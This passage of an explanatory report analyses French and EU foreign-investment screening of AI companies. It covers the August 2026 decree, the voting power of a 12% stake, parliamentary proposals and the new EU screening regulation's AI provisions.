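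Conditions are hard to enforce from outside a company. The screening office considers investors' yearly reports on their conditions inadequate and may introduce a standard form, according to McDermott. Conditions can also be loosened later. Investors asked for changes eight times in 2024, on average two years and ten months after the deal, and the minister agreed to seven, the French Treasury reports. The minister refused the eighth because the change would have done too much harm to an activity essential to public security. A director or an observer who attends the meetings where a company discusses its plans can object before a laboratory closes or a contract ends, while officials who rely on a yearly report may not find out until months later.

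## The case for the wider rule and the objections to it

Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu's office justified the decree by citing the danger of "opportunistic" non-European stakes in French companies listed outside the EU. "Opportunistic" suggests a buyer who waits for a low share price and then buys on the stock exchange, where the company has no say. Lecornu said the government had to support companies' growth as well as protect strategic interests. According to Joubioux, Lecornu's office chose the fast-track procedure to avoid "unduly undermining" companies' ability to raise money on the markets, which implies the government accepted that the rule could make fundraising harder.

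### What a fund can do with 12%

An investor with 12% of the votes may be able to block what others want to do, though it can't run the company. Under French law, shareholders need a majority of the votes cast to elect directors, and two-thirds to merge the company, change its articles of association or authorise new shares. Because only votes cast count, a stake carries more weight when other shareholders don't vote.

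Suppose an American fund holds 12 million of a company's 100 million votes, and shareholders cast 60 million votes at the annual meeting. To get its own candidate onto the board, the fund needs a majority of just over 30 million, which means winning about 18 million of the other 48 million votes, or 37.5%. To block a merger, it needs only about 8 million of those other votes.

| Turnout, including the fund | Fund's share of the votes cast | Support it needs from other voters to win a majority | Support it needs from other voters to block a two-thirds decision |
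|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13% | 42% | 23% |
| 60% | 20% | 38% | 17% |
| 40% | 30% | 29% | 5% |
| 30% | 40% | 17% | None |

Blocking new shares could badly hurt an AI company, because training models is expensive and many developers need to raise money every year or two. Shareholders usually authorise the board to issue shares many months in advance, so the threat isn't immediate. But when that authorisation runs out, a fund with 12% can bargain over its renewal.

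None of this lets the fund read the company's source code. Shareholders can see the accounts and the documents for general meetings, but they have no right to technical files. A fund that wants more has to get somebody onto the board or persuade managers to cooperate. The security risk therefore comes mostly from what the stake may lead to, such as pressure to sell a sensitive division or a head start in a takeover, though a takeover would itself need the minister's approval.

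The notification mainly gives officials time. American securities law already requires investors who acquire more than 5% of a company listed in the United States to disclose it publicly, but only after buying, and the disclosure gives France no power to object. Under the French rule, officials learn who the buyer is and what it plans while they can still stop the purchase. That justifies a two-week wait, provided that the officials reading the notification can tell a hostile buyer from an ordinary one.

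The 10% threshold is harder to defend than the extension to foreign exchanges, which only applies the same rule to companies listed in New York as to those listed in Paris. A shareholder with 5% of the capital can generally put a resolution on the agenda or ask a court to call a meeting, so an activist investor gains some of its most useful powers well below 10%.

### The same stake in a start-up

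In 2021 the economy minister defended the higher threshold for unlisted companies by pointing out that a new investor has less influence alongside a few large shareholders. For example, if the founders hold 70% of the votes and earlier investors 18%, a fund with the remaining 12% can't block anything by voting, because the founders hold more than two-thirds of the votes on their own.

But venture capital funds seldom rely on votes alone. A fund that buys 12% of a start-up usually signs an agreement with the other shareholders, which may give it a board seat, regular financial reports and a veto over the sale of the company or its intellectual property. Such a fund can learn much more about the company's research than a fund that buys 12% on Nasdaq and sees only public information. The agreement is subject to screening if it amounts to joint control, but many investor rights fall short of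 that.

A better argument for the distinction is that a start-up's founders negotiate with an investor and can usually refuse it, whereas a listed company can't choose who buys its shares. This protection depends on the founders' judgment and on how badly they need the money. A start-up with two months of cash left may accept an investor that officials would have turned down.

### What the deputies asked for

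In February 2026, after the disputes over Exaion, LMB Aerospace and Eutelsat, Lecornu asked the deputies Christophe Plassard (Horizons, centre-right), Jean-Louis Thiériot (Republican Right) and Charles Rodwell (Ensemble pour la République, centrist) to review the screening rules. Economy minister Roland Lescure told the Assemblée nationale that their mandate covered both the French and the European rules, and that the government particularly wanted to know whether to add new sectors. Plassard had just complained to him that the state's services worked but lacked resources, citing the 70 posts at SISSE, the ministry's economic security service.

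The three deputies delivered their report on 21 July and called for a "radical shift in posture". They argued that France had to strengthen its rules because geopolitical tension had made foreign investment more significant. They also recommended a doctrine of economic security and technological sovereignty that the government would back politically and circulate widely, according to Boursorama's *Un changement radical de posture* (2026).

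Joubioux describes the August decree as in line with several of the report's recommendations, without listing them. The government adopted the decree nine days after receiving the report. Officials were probably already working on it, since nine days is very little time to draft a text and obtain the Conseil d'État's opinion. The decree added no sectors, although Lescure had singled out sectors in February. The government carried out the recommendation on a doctrine separately, in September.

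François Jolivet of Horizons and Hervé de Lépinau of the far-right National Rally had gone much further in May 2025. Their evaluation, which the National Rally had requested, drew on interviews with more than fifty people. Jolivet and de Lépinau concluded that dependence on foreign finance had put France in a position of "subjection" that could irreparably harm its sovereignty. Several of their 22 proposals would affect AI companies more than the August 2026 decree does.

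| Proposal | Possible effect on an AI company |
|---|---|
| Vary the thresholds and nationality rules with the sensitivity of the business | A maker of military AI could face a lower threshold than a maker of hospital software |
| Let the state intervene after a deal has closed | Officials could act if a company's work became sensitive after the investment |
| Cover deals that give decisive influence, and some others without control | A small stake with strong contractual rights could need approval |
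| Cover new sites | A foreign group might need approval to open a laboratory in Paris |
| Add data centres, new technologies and AI, among others, to the list of sectors | Screening could reach AI work other than research |
| Charge investors a filing fee in proportion to the deal's value | A large funding round would cost more to file than a small one |

AI research was already on the list, but the proposal to add AI would still widen the rule if it covered companies that sell or run AI systems, or if it dropped the condition that the research be intended for a sensitive use. A general-purpose model developer without a defence contract would then know that it was covered. Thousands of ordinary software companies would be covered too, unless the government drafted the entry narrowly.

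The power to intervene after closing would change the system most. Suppose an American fund buys 20% of a start-up that makes customer-service chatbots. Two years later, the start-up adapts its model to plan military missions. Today the minister can't reopen the investment. With the new power, the minister could demand conditions or perhaps a sale. This would create uncertainty for investors, because the minister could reopen their investment if the company later took up sensitive work. A short time limit would reassure them, but AI is so adaptable that a company could find a military use for it after the limit has passed.

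None of the 22 proposals mentions companies listed outside Europe, the gap in the rules that the decree closed a year later. The government had until the end of August 2025 to respond to the evaluation, and the law firm Linklaters (2025) expected parliament to debate possible legislation afterwards. Dechert now thinks the proposals may at most influence how France adjusts its rules to apply the new EU regulation.

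### Does the rule make capital scarcer?

Many French technology companies list in New York to reach American investors. If those investors face more paperwork when buying shares in French companies than in others, some may invest elsewhere or demand a lower price.

How much a delay matters depends on who receives the money. When a fund buys existing shares on Nasdaq, it pays other shareholders and the company gets nothing. A delay then harms the company only indirectly, by making its shares a little harder to sell. A sale of new shares is more urgent because the company needs the proceeds.

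Suppose a company with 100 million shares wants to raise €75 million by selling 15 million new shares at €5 each to an American fund that holds none. The fund would own 15 million of 115 million shares, or 13%, so it must notify the ministry first. It could buy about 11.1 million shares immediately for €55.5 million, which would give it a 10% stake, and buy the rest after the ten business days. Its lawyers would have to make sure that a binding promise to buy the second batch didn't count toward the threshold.

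The wait also exposes the deal to changes in the share price. If a young technology company's shares typically move by 4% a day, and daily moves are independent, the typical move over ten trading days is 4% times the square root of ten, or about 13%. If the minister objects and a full review lasts until late May, as in the earlier example, the typical move over roughly 95 trading days is about 39%. Few investors would fix a price that far ahead without asking for a discount.

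The fast track therefore addresses much of the criticism when the minister doesn't object. Most American shareholders hold far less than 10% of any one company and will never need to notify anyone. For those who do, the burden depends on how likely they think a full review is. There are only four notifications a year, so they have little experience to judge by, and an investor who knows France less well may expect a full review.

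The available figures don't show that screening drives investors away, but they are a weak test. Gide notes that France was Europe's leading destination for foreign investment in 2025 for the seventh year in a row. That ranking appears to come from the consultancy EY, which counts new and expanded sites, and France doesn't screen new sites. Acquisitions are a better guide, and foreign investors made 339 in France in 2025, more than in any other EU country except Germany.

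Across the EU, acquisitions rose by 4% that year while investment in new sites fell by 4.3%. National screening authorities handled 4,773 cases, up from 3,136 in 2024. Screening mostly targets acquisitions, so if it were the main thing holding investors back, acquisitions would probably have done worse than new sites. But acquisitions might have grown faster without screening, and the totals are weak evidence of how it affects young AI companies selling minority stakes.

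A proper test of the August 2026 decree would compare the share prices of newly covered companies with those of similar foreign companies, before and after the announcement. With a few dozen companies at most, a small effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. Any large effect would more likely come from full reviews and conditions, which existed before the decree.

### Protection and money

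Thiériot, who helped write the July report, praised France's screening as among the strongest in Europe but said that protecting companies was not enough: "We must also give them the means to grow." Patrick Martin, president of France's largest employers' federation, had made a similar point before the decree, in an interview quoted by MEDEF (2026). He said that economic sovereignty can't be created by decree and has to be financed, organised and defended.

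Both men argued that a refusal helps only if the company can then find money elsewhere, but neither was asking the state to stop screening. An AI developer that loses an American investor and finds no replacement may dismiss its researchers. They can then join an American laboratory without any approval, and France would lose their know-how even though it had blocked the investment.

Plassard described the problem to the Assemblée nationale as a narrow ridge between companies' need for capital and the country's need for independence. He cited a survey of industrial investment in which 78% of the money invested in France came from abroad. Industrial investment differs from investment in AI research, but the figure gives an idea of how much French or European money would be needed if the government refused foreign investors more often.

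The government has tried to raise more of that money at home. In June 2026, Lescure announced a new phase of the Tibi initiative, under which insurers and other large investors commit funds to technology companies. Clubic's *13 milliards d'euros pour la tech française et européenne* (2026) puts the private money raised at €13 billion. That is ten times ASML's investment in Mistral, but it has to cover every field of technology, in France and elsewhere in Europe.

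Jolivet and de Lépinau would tie public money more directly to screening. They want the state's shareholding agency, the public bank Bpifrance and the state-owned financial institution Caisse des dépôts to coordinate so that they can offer an alternative when the minister refuses an investor. They would also give the shareholding agency the dividends from state-owned companies to spend on the most strategic sales. This could make refusals more credible, because investors and founders would know that the state could offer an alternative. But it could also tempt founders to present an ordinary shortage of money as a matter of national security.

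The parliamentary inquiry that questioned officials about LMB ended in June 2026 with broader criticism of investment funds. Its rapporteur, Aurélie Trouvé, told the Assemblée nationale that much of the French economy now depended on these funds and that some preyed on the companies they bought. The inquiry made 40 recommendations. According to its press kit, they include a public fund for companies in difficulty and public aid that depends strictly on whether a buyer keeps its promises.

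Screening can do little about most of what worried the inquiry. A fund that loads a company with debt or closes a profitable factory may do serious damage without endangering national security, and a French fund with no foreign owner isn't screened. But private-equity ownership can raise a security concern when the fund sells. Funds normally sell their companies after some years, so a sensitive business owned by a French fund may soon be looking for a foreign buyer, as LMB was.

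### The companies the rule still misses

Critics who think the controls are too weak can point to the start-ups for which the threshold remains 25%. Plassard's bill on economic security rests on the claim that eight in ten attacks on strategic companies target small and medium-sized ones, according to Theatrum Belli's *Proposition de loi de sécurisation de l'économie française*. The figure suggests that the companies foreigners most want to reach are often too small to be listed on Nasdaq, but it doesn't show that small stakes in start-ups are dangerous, because it covers cyberattacks and espionage as well as hostile share purchases.

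France could lower the threshold to 10% for unlisted companies too. A funding round usually takes months to negotiate, so a wait of ten business days would matter less than it does for a purchase on the stock exchange. But start-ups sell shares far more often than investors cross 10% in listed companies, and each round may bring in several foreign funds. The office would receive many more notifications, most of them for harmless investments, and would have less time to review the dangerous ones.

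Jolivet and de Lépinau propose varying the threshold with the sensitivity of the company's work, which would avoid some of this. A start-up that designs targeting software could have a 10% threshold, while one that helps hospitals schedule operations could keep 25%. But many AI companies can't say how sensitive their work is, and a founder would need to know before speaking to investors.

Companies listed only on Euronext Growth are a more awkward omission. They can be widely held, and a stake in one can be cheap. A 12% stake in a company worth €50 million costs about €6 million, so an opportunistic purchase is easier than in a large company on Nasdaq. The government has not explained why the decree covers companies listed in Tokyo and Toronto but keeps the threshold at 25% for those on Euronext Growth. It may have wanted to spare small companies the burden, although the investor does the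 filing.

The exchanges of Shanghai and Mumbai matter less for now, because a French AI company has little reason to list only there.

A company can also avoid the 10% threshold by moving its legal seat abroad, as Criteo planned to do. But if a new foreign parent takes over the French business, that step may need the minister's approval, and a later investor would still need approval to take control of the French subsidiary.

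Founders who expect to raise money in America can avoid the problem from the start by creating an American parent company and keeping their researchers in a French subsidiary. This limits how far the government can tighten the rule, because every extra demand on French companies gives founders another reason to put the parent company elsewhere. Founders are unlikely to base the parent company abroad to avoid two weeks' notice, but they might do so to avoid a 10% threshold for every start-up combined with a power to reopen deals years later.

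### The September doctrine

On the day he received the three deputies' report, Lescure announced a national conference on economic security for September and a "global doctrine" on the subject. He said economic security went well beyond who buys which company, according to an AFP report in Médias24's *Le gouvernement annonce des assises et une doctrine sur la sécurité économique*. The government published the doctrine on 24 September 2026, though state services already had one for internal use, Le Monde Informatique reports.

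The doctrine distinguishes three kinds of threat: financial threats, including takeovers and the purchase of stakes; the theft or capture of scientific knowledge and information, including by cyberattack; and destabilisation. Screening deals with the financial threat and only indirectly with the others. This matters for AI companies because someone who breaks into a company's servers and copies a model's weights obtains more of its technology than an investor with 12% of the votes could.

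Besides AI, the government named cybersecurity, health industries and parts of farming and food as fields where France must keep control of its technology. It also promised to give more attention to start-ups and to subcontractors in technology supply chains, most of which the August decree doesn't cover. The promise may lead officials to watch these companies more closely or warn their founders about risky investors, but it doesn't lower the 25% threshold or give the minister a new power.

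The doctrine aims to protect assets that are essential to national security and also those that support France's capacity to innovate and compete. The second aim is hard to reconcile with the law on screening. The minister can't refuse an investment for that reason alone, because European law rules out purely economic motives.

*Comment penser la sécurité économique*, by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, asks how a government can avoid extending economic security without limit. It warns that treating all of economic life as a security matter is useless or even dangerously counterproductive. AI makes the temptation to do so stronger, because it is useful in nearly every industry and officials can imagine a security use for almost any advance. A doctrine that helped them choose a few dozen companies to watch would be more useful than one that treated every AI company as strategic.

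Others think France acted too slowly. In a study summarised in Theatrum Belli's *La France face à l'ingérence économique*, Didier Gros points out that official reports had raised the subject of economic security in 1994 and 2003, but France had no public policy on it until 2019.

The ministry wants to tighten its controls without scaring investors away, according to Boursorama's *Concilier sécurité économique et investissements étrangers, l'exercice d'équilibriste de Bercy* (2026). Some deputies want it to move faster. A bill that Philippe Juvin tabled on 27 March 2026 would extend screening further into health, digital technology, food and information, and impose tougher conditions on the investors the minister approves, according to Theatrum Belli's *Proposition de loi du député Philippe Juvin*.

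The government could make several of the proposed changes without parliament. The minister can add a critical technology by order, and a decree can add a sector or lower a threshold, as decrees since 2018 have done. A power to intervene in deals that needed no approval when they closed would probably require a new law, because the current one is based on approving deals in advance.

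## The new EU regulation and the rules in Britain, Germany and the United States

France can change much of its screening system by decree, but only within EU law. For decades, that law mainly limited what member states could block. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on 17 June 2026, also requires every member state, from 17 January 2028, to screen foreign investments in certain sectors, including part of the AI industry. France already goes beyond the regulation's minimum requirements in most respects, but it falls short in several that matter to AI companies.

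### What a state may block

Screening restricts two freedoms under the EU treaty. Freedom of establishment lets a company from one member state set up or take over a business in another. Free movement of capital also covers smaller stakes and money from outside the EU, so an American fund with 12% of a French company can in principle rely on it.

A state can restrict both only to counter a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, the test that the EU Court of Justice applied to France in 2000. The new regulation repeats this test and gives examples, including risks to essential public services, the supply of essential products, relations with other countries or military interests.

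The Court showed how strict the test can be in its Xella judgment of July 2023. Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian maker of building materials, belonged to a European group whose ultimate parent company was in Bermuda. It wanted to buy a company that owned a gravel, sand and clay quarry in Hungary, but the Hungarian government blocked the purchase to protect the supply of raw materials to builders. The Court ruled that Xella could rely on freedom of establishment because it was an EU company, regardless of who ultimately owned it. It also found that a secure supply of gravel was not a serious enough interest to justify the ban.

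France can still screen a European buyer under the judgment, but it needs a strong reason to refuse one. Its refusal of the Swedish bid for Eutelsat's ground stations looks much easier to defend than the Hungarian ban, because the French army uses the stations. An AI developer that works for the army would be a similar case. If France blocked a German company from buying a maker of recruitment chatbots, the case would be much closer to the Hungarian one over the gravel quarry.

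### EU buyers with owners outside Europe

The 2019 regulation, which the new one replaces, covered only investments that foreign investors made directly. If an American group bought a French company through an Irish subsidiary, the purchase generally fell outside it, although France and many other states screened such deals under national law. The new regulation also covers investments made through any EU company that a foreign investor controls, directly or indirectly. According to its preamble, the foreign owner has the same power over the acquired company whether it buys directly or through a subsidiary, and may be subject to a foreign government's laws or influence.

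The new regulation doesn't overturn the Xella ruling, because a regulation ranks below the EU treaties. Member states will have to examine more purchases by foreign-owned EU companies, but they can still block one only to counter a serious threat.

The regulation still does not cover purchases by EU investors with no owners from outside the EU. France can require approval when a wholly German group takes control of a French AI company, but only under French law and the EU treaties.

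Under the EU regulation, whether an individual counts as a foreign investor depends on nationality, not residence. A German citizen living in Zurich is therefore not a foreign investor under EU rules, although France treats that person as non-European.

### What every state must screen

The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026. Member states have 18 months to implement its minimum requirements, according to the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026). The old rules will continue to apply to investments that are complete or under review on 17 January 2028.

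From that date, a foreign investor will need approval in advance to invest in a company that

- develops, makes or sells military goods, or dual-use goods on the EU's export-control list;
- does research on, develops or produces semiconductors or quantum technologies;
- does research on or develops certain AI technologies;
- works in transport, energy or digital infrastructure, if its own state considers it critical;
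- extracts, processes, recycles or stockpiles strategic raw materials, or explores for them;
- runs core financial infrastructure, such as a clearing house, a stock exchange or a major payment system;
- owns, develops or runs voter databases, voting systems or similar election systems.

Member states can add other sectors, as France has done. New factories and laboratories are exempt from the approval requirement, though a member state may choose to screen them.

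The regulation sets no percentage of votes above which an investor must file. It applies when an investment creates a lasting link and lets the investor take an effective part in running or controlling the company. An investor can take such a part without controlling the company, for example through a large presence on the board, a contract or the company's dependence on it as a supplier. The regulation excludes purely financial investors who do not intend to influence the company. A fund with 8% of the votes and two board seats could therefore be covered, while one with 12% that never contacts the managers might not be.

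### The wording on AI

The AI entry applies to a company that "conducts research in or develops artificial intelligence technologies" described in an annex. The annex covers technology or know-how "specifically related to" AI systems used for either of the following:

- general-purpose AI models, or AI systems based on them, "suitable for the development of space or defence application";
- "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or AI systems based on them.

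Both descriptions rely on the EU's AI Act of 2024. The act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of different tasks, and it classes the most capable of these models as having systemic risk. As adopted, it presumed that a model belonged to this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The grammar leaves it unclear whether a general-purpose model itself has to be suitable for space or defence work, or only the systems based on it. The condition probably applies to the models too, because otherwise every general-purpose model would be covered and models with systemic risk would not need to be listed separately.

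The French test treats AI research as sensitive only if it is intended for use in a sensitive activity, whereas whether a model is "suitable" depends on what it can do, regardless of its developer's plans. A developer of a capable model therefore can't avoid screening by pointing out that all its customers are civilian. If the model has systemic risk, officials don't have to consider its possible uses at all.

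| Company | French test in late 2026 | EU minimum from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of military image-analysis software, without a general-purpose model | Covered | Covered if the software is on the military or dual-use list |
| General-purpose developer with a substantial defence contract | Almost certainly covered | Almost certainly covered |
| General-purpose developer without a defence contract | Uncertain | Covered if the model suits space or defence work or has systemic risk |
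| Developer of AI for electricity grids, without a general-purpose model | Covered if the research is intended for an essential service | Not covered by the AI entry |
| Cloud provider renting out AI chips | Depends on its customers | Covered if France considers it critical |
| Start-up building a recruitment chatbot on a leading model | Probably not covered | Covered on a literal reading |

The last row could cause the most trouble. A start-up that builds a recruitment chatbot on one of the most capable models is developing an AI system based on a model with systemic risk. Read literally, the regulation requires France to screen foreign investments in that start-up, even though recruitment has no obvious link to security. Thousands of European software companies now build products this way.

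A state could argue for a narrower reading. The preamble refers to "certain" AI technologies and justifies including them by their strategic importance, which a recruitment chatbot lacks. The state could also argue that the start-up's know-how relates to hiring and not specifically to AI. But the annex has no exception for harmless uses, so investors will probably ask for one in national guidelines.

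The EU can't quickly correct the wording. The Commission can update the regulation's lists of EU programmes and of technologies relevant to risk assessments, but changing the annex that defines AI requires new legislation. The first evaluation of the regulation is due by 17 January 2031. The Commission can, however, change the AI Act's computing threshold, which would alter how many models count as having systemic risk.

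### How states comment on each other's cases

A French AI company may have a laboratory in Munich or supply software to the Dutch army, so its sale can affect security in other countries. The regulation requires France to tell the other member states and the Commission about some of the deals it reviews.

France must do so within 15 calendar days of the filing if the company is in one of the compulsory sectors and the investor presents a particular risk. An investor presents such a risk if a foreign government controls it, it is under EU sanctions, a member state has previously refused it, or it seriously breached earlier conditions.

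For other investors, France must notify a deal within 45 days if it opens an in-depth investigation and the company either takes part in an EU programme on the regulation's list or belongs to a group with a subsidiary in another member state. The listed programmes include Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund, so an AI laboratory with a European grant may meet the programme condition.

Another state then has 15 days to announce that it will comment and 20 days from the same starting point to send its comments. The Commission has 20 days to announce an opinion and 30 to issue it. The deadlines are longer if a state or the Commission asks for more information. A state comments if it sees a risk to its own security or has useful information. The Commission normally issues an opinion when a deal could affect several states or an EU programme.

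The state where the company is based makes the final decision. It must give "due consideration" to comments and opinions, attend a meeting if the others ask for one, and explain any disagreement within seven days of its decision taking effect. Neither Germany nor the Commission can overturn France's decision to approve or refuse a sale.

States and the Commission can also raise concerns about an unnotified deal up to 15 months after it closes. The Commission can issue an opinion on several investments together. For example, if one foreign fund bought small stakes in AI developers in Paris, Munich and Helsinki, the Commission could warn all the states about the combination, even if each purchase looked harmless on its own.

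### What France has to change by January 2028

France must send the Commission its updated rules by 17 January 2028. Among other changes, the French entry for critical technologies has to cover the production of semiconductors and quantum technologies as well as research. The law firm McDermott expected the regulation to add production to this category, but the final text does not do so for AI. France also has to cover election systems and core financial infrastructure, unless it can show that its existing entries cover these. For the AI models in the annex, France has to drop the condition that the research be intended for a sensitive use.

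The French guidelines may need another change for AI. They limit the research category to work that has not reached industrial production, while the EU regulation applies to companies that develop the listed technologies, whether or not a product is on sale.

The regulation's effect on the 25% threshold for unlisted companies is less clear. The preamble allows states to set thresholds for voting rights. But an American fund that buys 15% of a start-up, with a board seat and a veto over important decisions, may well take an effective part in running it. The regulation would then seem to require France to screen the deal, even though the stake is below France's threshold. France could lower the threshold, or it could require approval for smaller stakes that carry strong contractual rights, which would disrupt ordinary investors less. Jolivet and de Lépinau proposed something similar in 2025.

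The fast-track procedure is too short for some investors, because the other EU states and the Commission can still respond after it ends. Suppose a fund controlled by a Gulf government wants 12% of a listed French model developer, with a board seat, and notifies the ministry on Wednesday 1 March 2028. The minister's ten business days end on 15 March, but France has until 16 March to tell the other states and the Commission. If France used all 15 days, the other states could comment until 5 April and the Commission could issue an opinion until 15 April. The minister would have to object to the notification simply to gain time, unless the government lengthens the procedure for such cases.

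France also has a smaller adjustment to make to the first phase of the full review. The regulation allows 45 calendar days from a complete filing, while France allows 30 business days, normally 42 calendar days. Public holidays can push the French period past 45 days. For an application filed on 28 April 2028, the first phase could last until 15 June, or 48 days.

France may also need a power to reopen deals. The regulation requires states to be able to examine, for at least 15 months after closing, investments that fall within their screening rules but need no prior approval. The government could argue that France has no such investments, because every transaction on its list needs approval. The fast track weakens that argument, because an investor who hears nothing for ten business days becomes exempt from applying. If the requirement covers these exemptions, a fund whose stake in a Nasdaq-listed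 company crossed 10% could face a review more than a year later.

The regulation also forbids discrimination between non-EU countries. France applies its voting-rights thresholds to American and British investors but not to investors from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Those three countries have a separate treaty with the EU on free movement of capital, which may justify the difference, but the regulation contains no exception for them.

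### How often European states intervene

All 27 EU member states now have a screening law. Croatia, Cyprus and Greece adopted theirs in 2025, and Bulgaria and Ireland began applying theirs the same year, according to the law firm Gide. Its figures come from the Commission's sixth annual report on screening, which InfoEUROPA's *Sexto informe inversiones extranjeras directas en la Unión* (2026) lists as COM(2026) 529 final of 14 October 2026.

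The 4,773 cases that national authorities handled in 2025 were 52% more than the year before, and they include cases that the authorities opened on their own initiative. Those they formally screened ended as follows:

| Outcome in 2025 | Share of formally screened cases |
|---|---|
| Cleared without conditions | 87% |
| Cleared with conditions | 9% |
| Prohibited | About 1% |
| Withdrawn by the investor | 3% |

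These shares hardly changed from 2024. The Commission concludes that screening is becoming routine and not more restrictive.

The number of cases is a poor measure of how many risky investments Europe receives. The EU had roughly 2,400 foreign acquisitions that year and about twice as many cases. Authorities receive filings for deals that turn out to need no review, and a purchase involving several countries can produce a case in each. A new law can also raise the total sharply. Dechert notes that Sweden's first full year of screening strongly influenced the 2024 figure because it brought in many notifications that were out of scope or harmless.

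France attached conditions to about 25% of the applications it decided in 2025, even with out-of-scope applications included in the total. French officials may be stricter, or the deals they review may be more sensitive, but the totals don't show which.

### A 12% stake under French and European rules

A non-European fund that buys 12% of a listed French company developing AI for military and civilian use must notify the French ministry if the 10% threshold applies to companies on that exchange. From January 2028, the EU's minimum screening rules will apply to a similar purchase in any member state, including France and Germany.

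| Question | France in late 2026 | EU minimum from 17 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the fund file? | Yes, before crossing 10% | Yes, if the stake lets it take an effective part in running the company |
| Is there a fixed threshold? | 10% if listed on a qualifying exchange, 25% if not | No, but states may set their own |
| Which AI work counts? | Research intended for a sensitive activity | General-purpose models that suit space or defence work or have systemic risk, and systems based on them |
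| How long is the first review? | Ten business days for the notification, then up to 30 for a full application | Up to 45 calendar days |
| How long can an in-depth review last? | Up to 45 more business days | No fixed limit |

The company's military work could also bring it under the regulation's separate entries for military and dual-use goods, even if its AI isn't based on a general-purpose model.

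Germany already screens foreign investments under its own law. Thiériot cited a German threshold of 10% in 2020, but that figure is too old for an investor to rely on. According to Mondaq's *Reform of the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, which examines the effect on German practice, the new regulation requires member states for the first time to have a screening system, and sets requirements for the procedure and the decision. Germany can keep its own thresholds and cover more kinds of AI, so the fund's obligations in Germany and France will still differ after 2028. If the fund also bought 12% of a German rival, France could send Germany its comments.

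Britain and the United States are not bound by the regulation, so neither has to adopt its wording on AI or its 45-day limit. Britain screens investments under its National Security and Investment Act 2021, and the United States reviews them through CFIUS, a committee of government departments and agencies. French approval does not replace any approval these countries require. An investor in a company with British or American subsidiaries has to check separately whether it must file there, at what level of ownership, how the rules define AI and how long a review takes.

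Jolivet and de Lépinau proposed a British-style power to intervene after a deal has closed. The EU regulation moves toward this, but its 15-month power applies only to investments within a state's screening rules. If a French start-up took up military work after a deal that fell outside those rules, the minister would still have no clear right to reopen the deal.

France's rules are stricter than the European minimum for the fund in this example. The fund must notify the ministry before crossing 10% even if it never intends to speak to the company's managers, whereas the EU regulation does not cover purely financial investments. France also screens AI research for hospitals, power grids and other essential services even when no general-purpose model is involved, and wholly European buyers need French approval to take control.

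France's rules are looser for developers of general-purpose models that have no clear sensitive purpose, and for investors in unlisted companies, who can usually take a 12% stake and a board seat without notifying the ministry.
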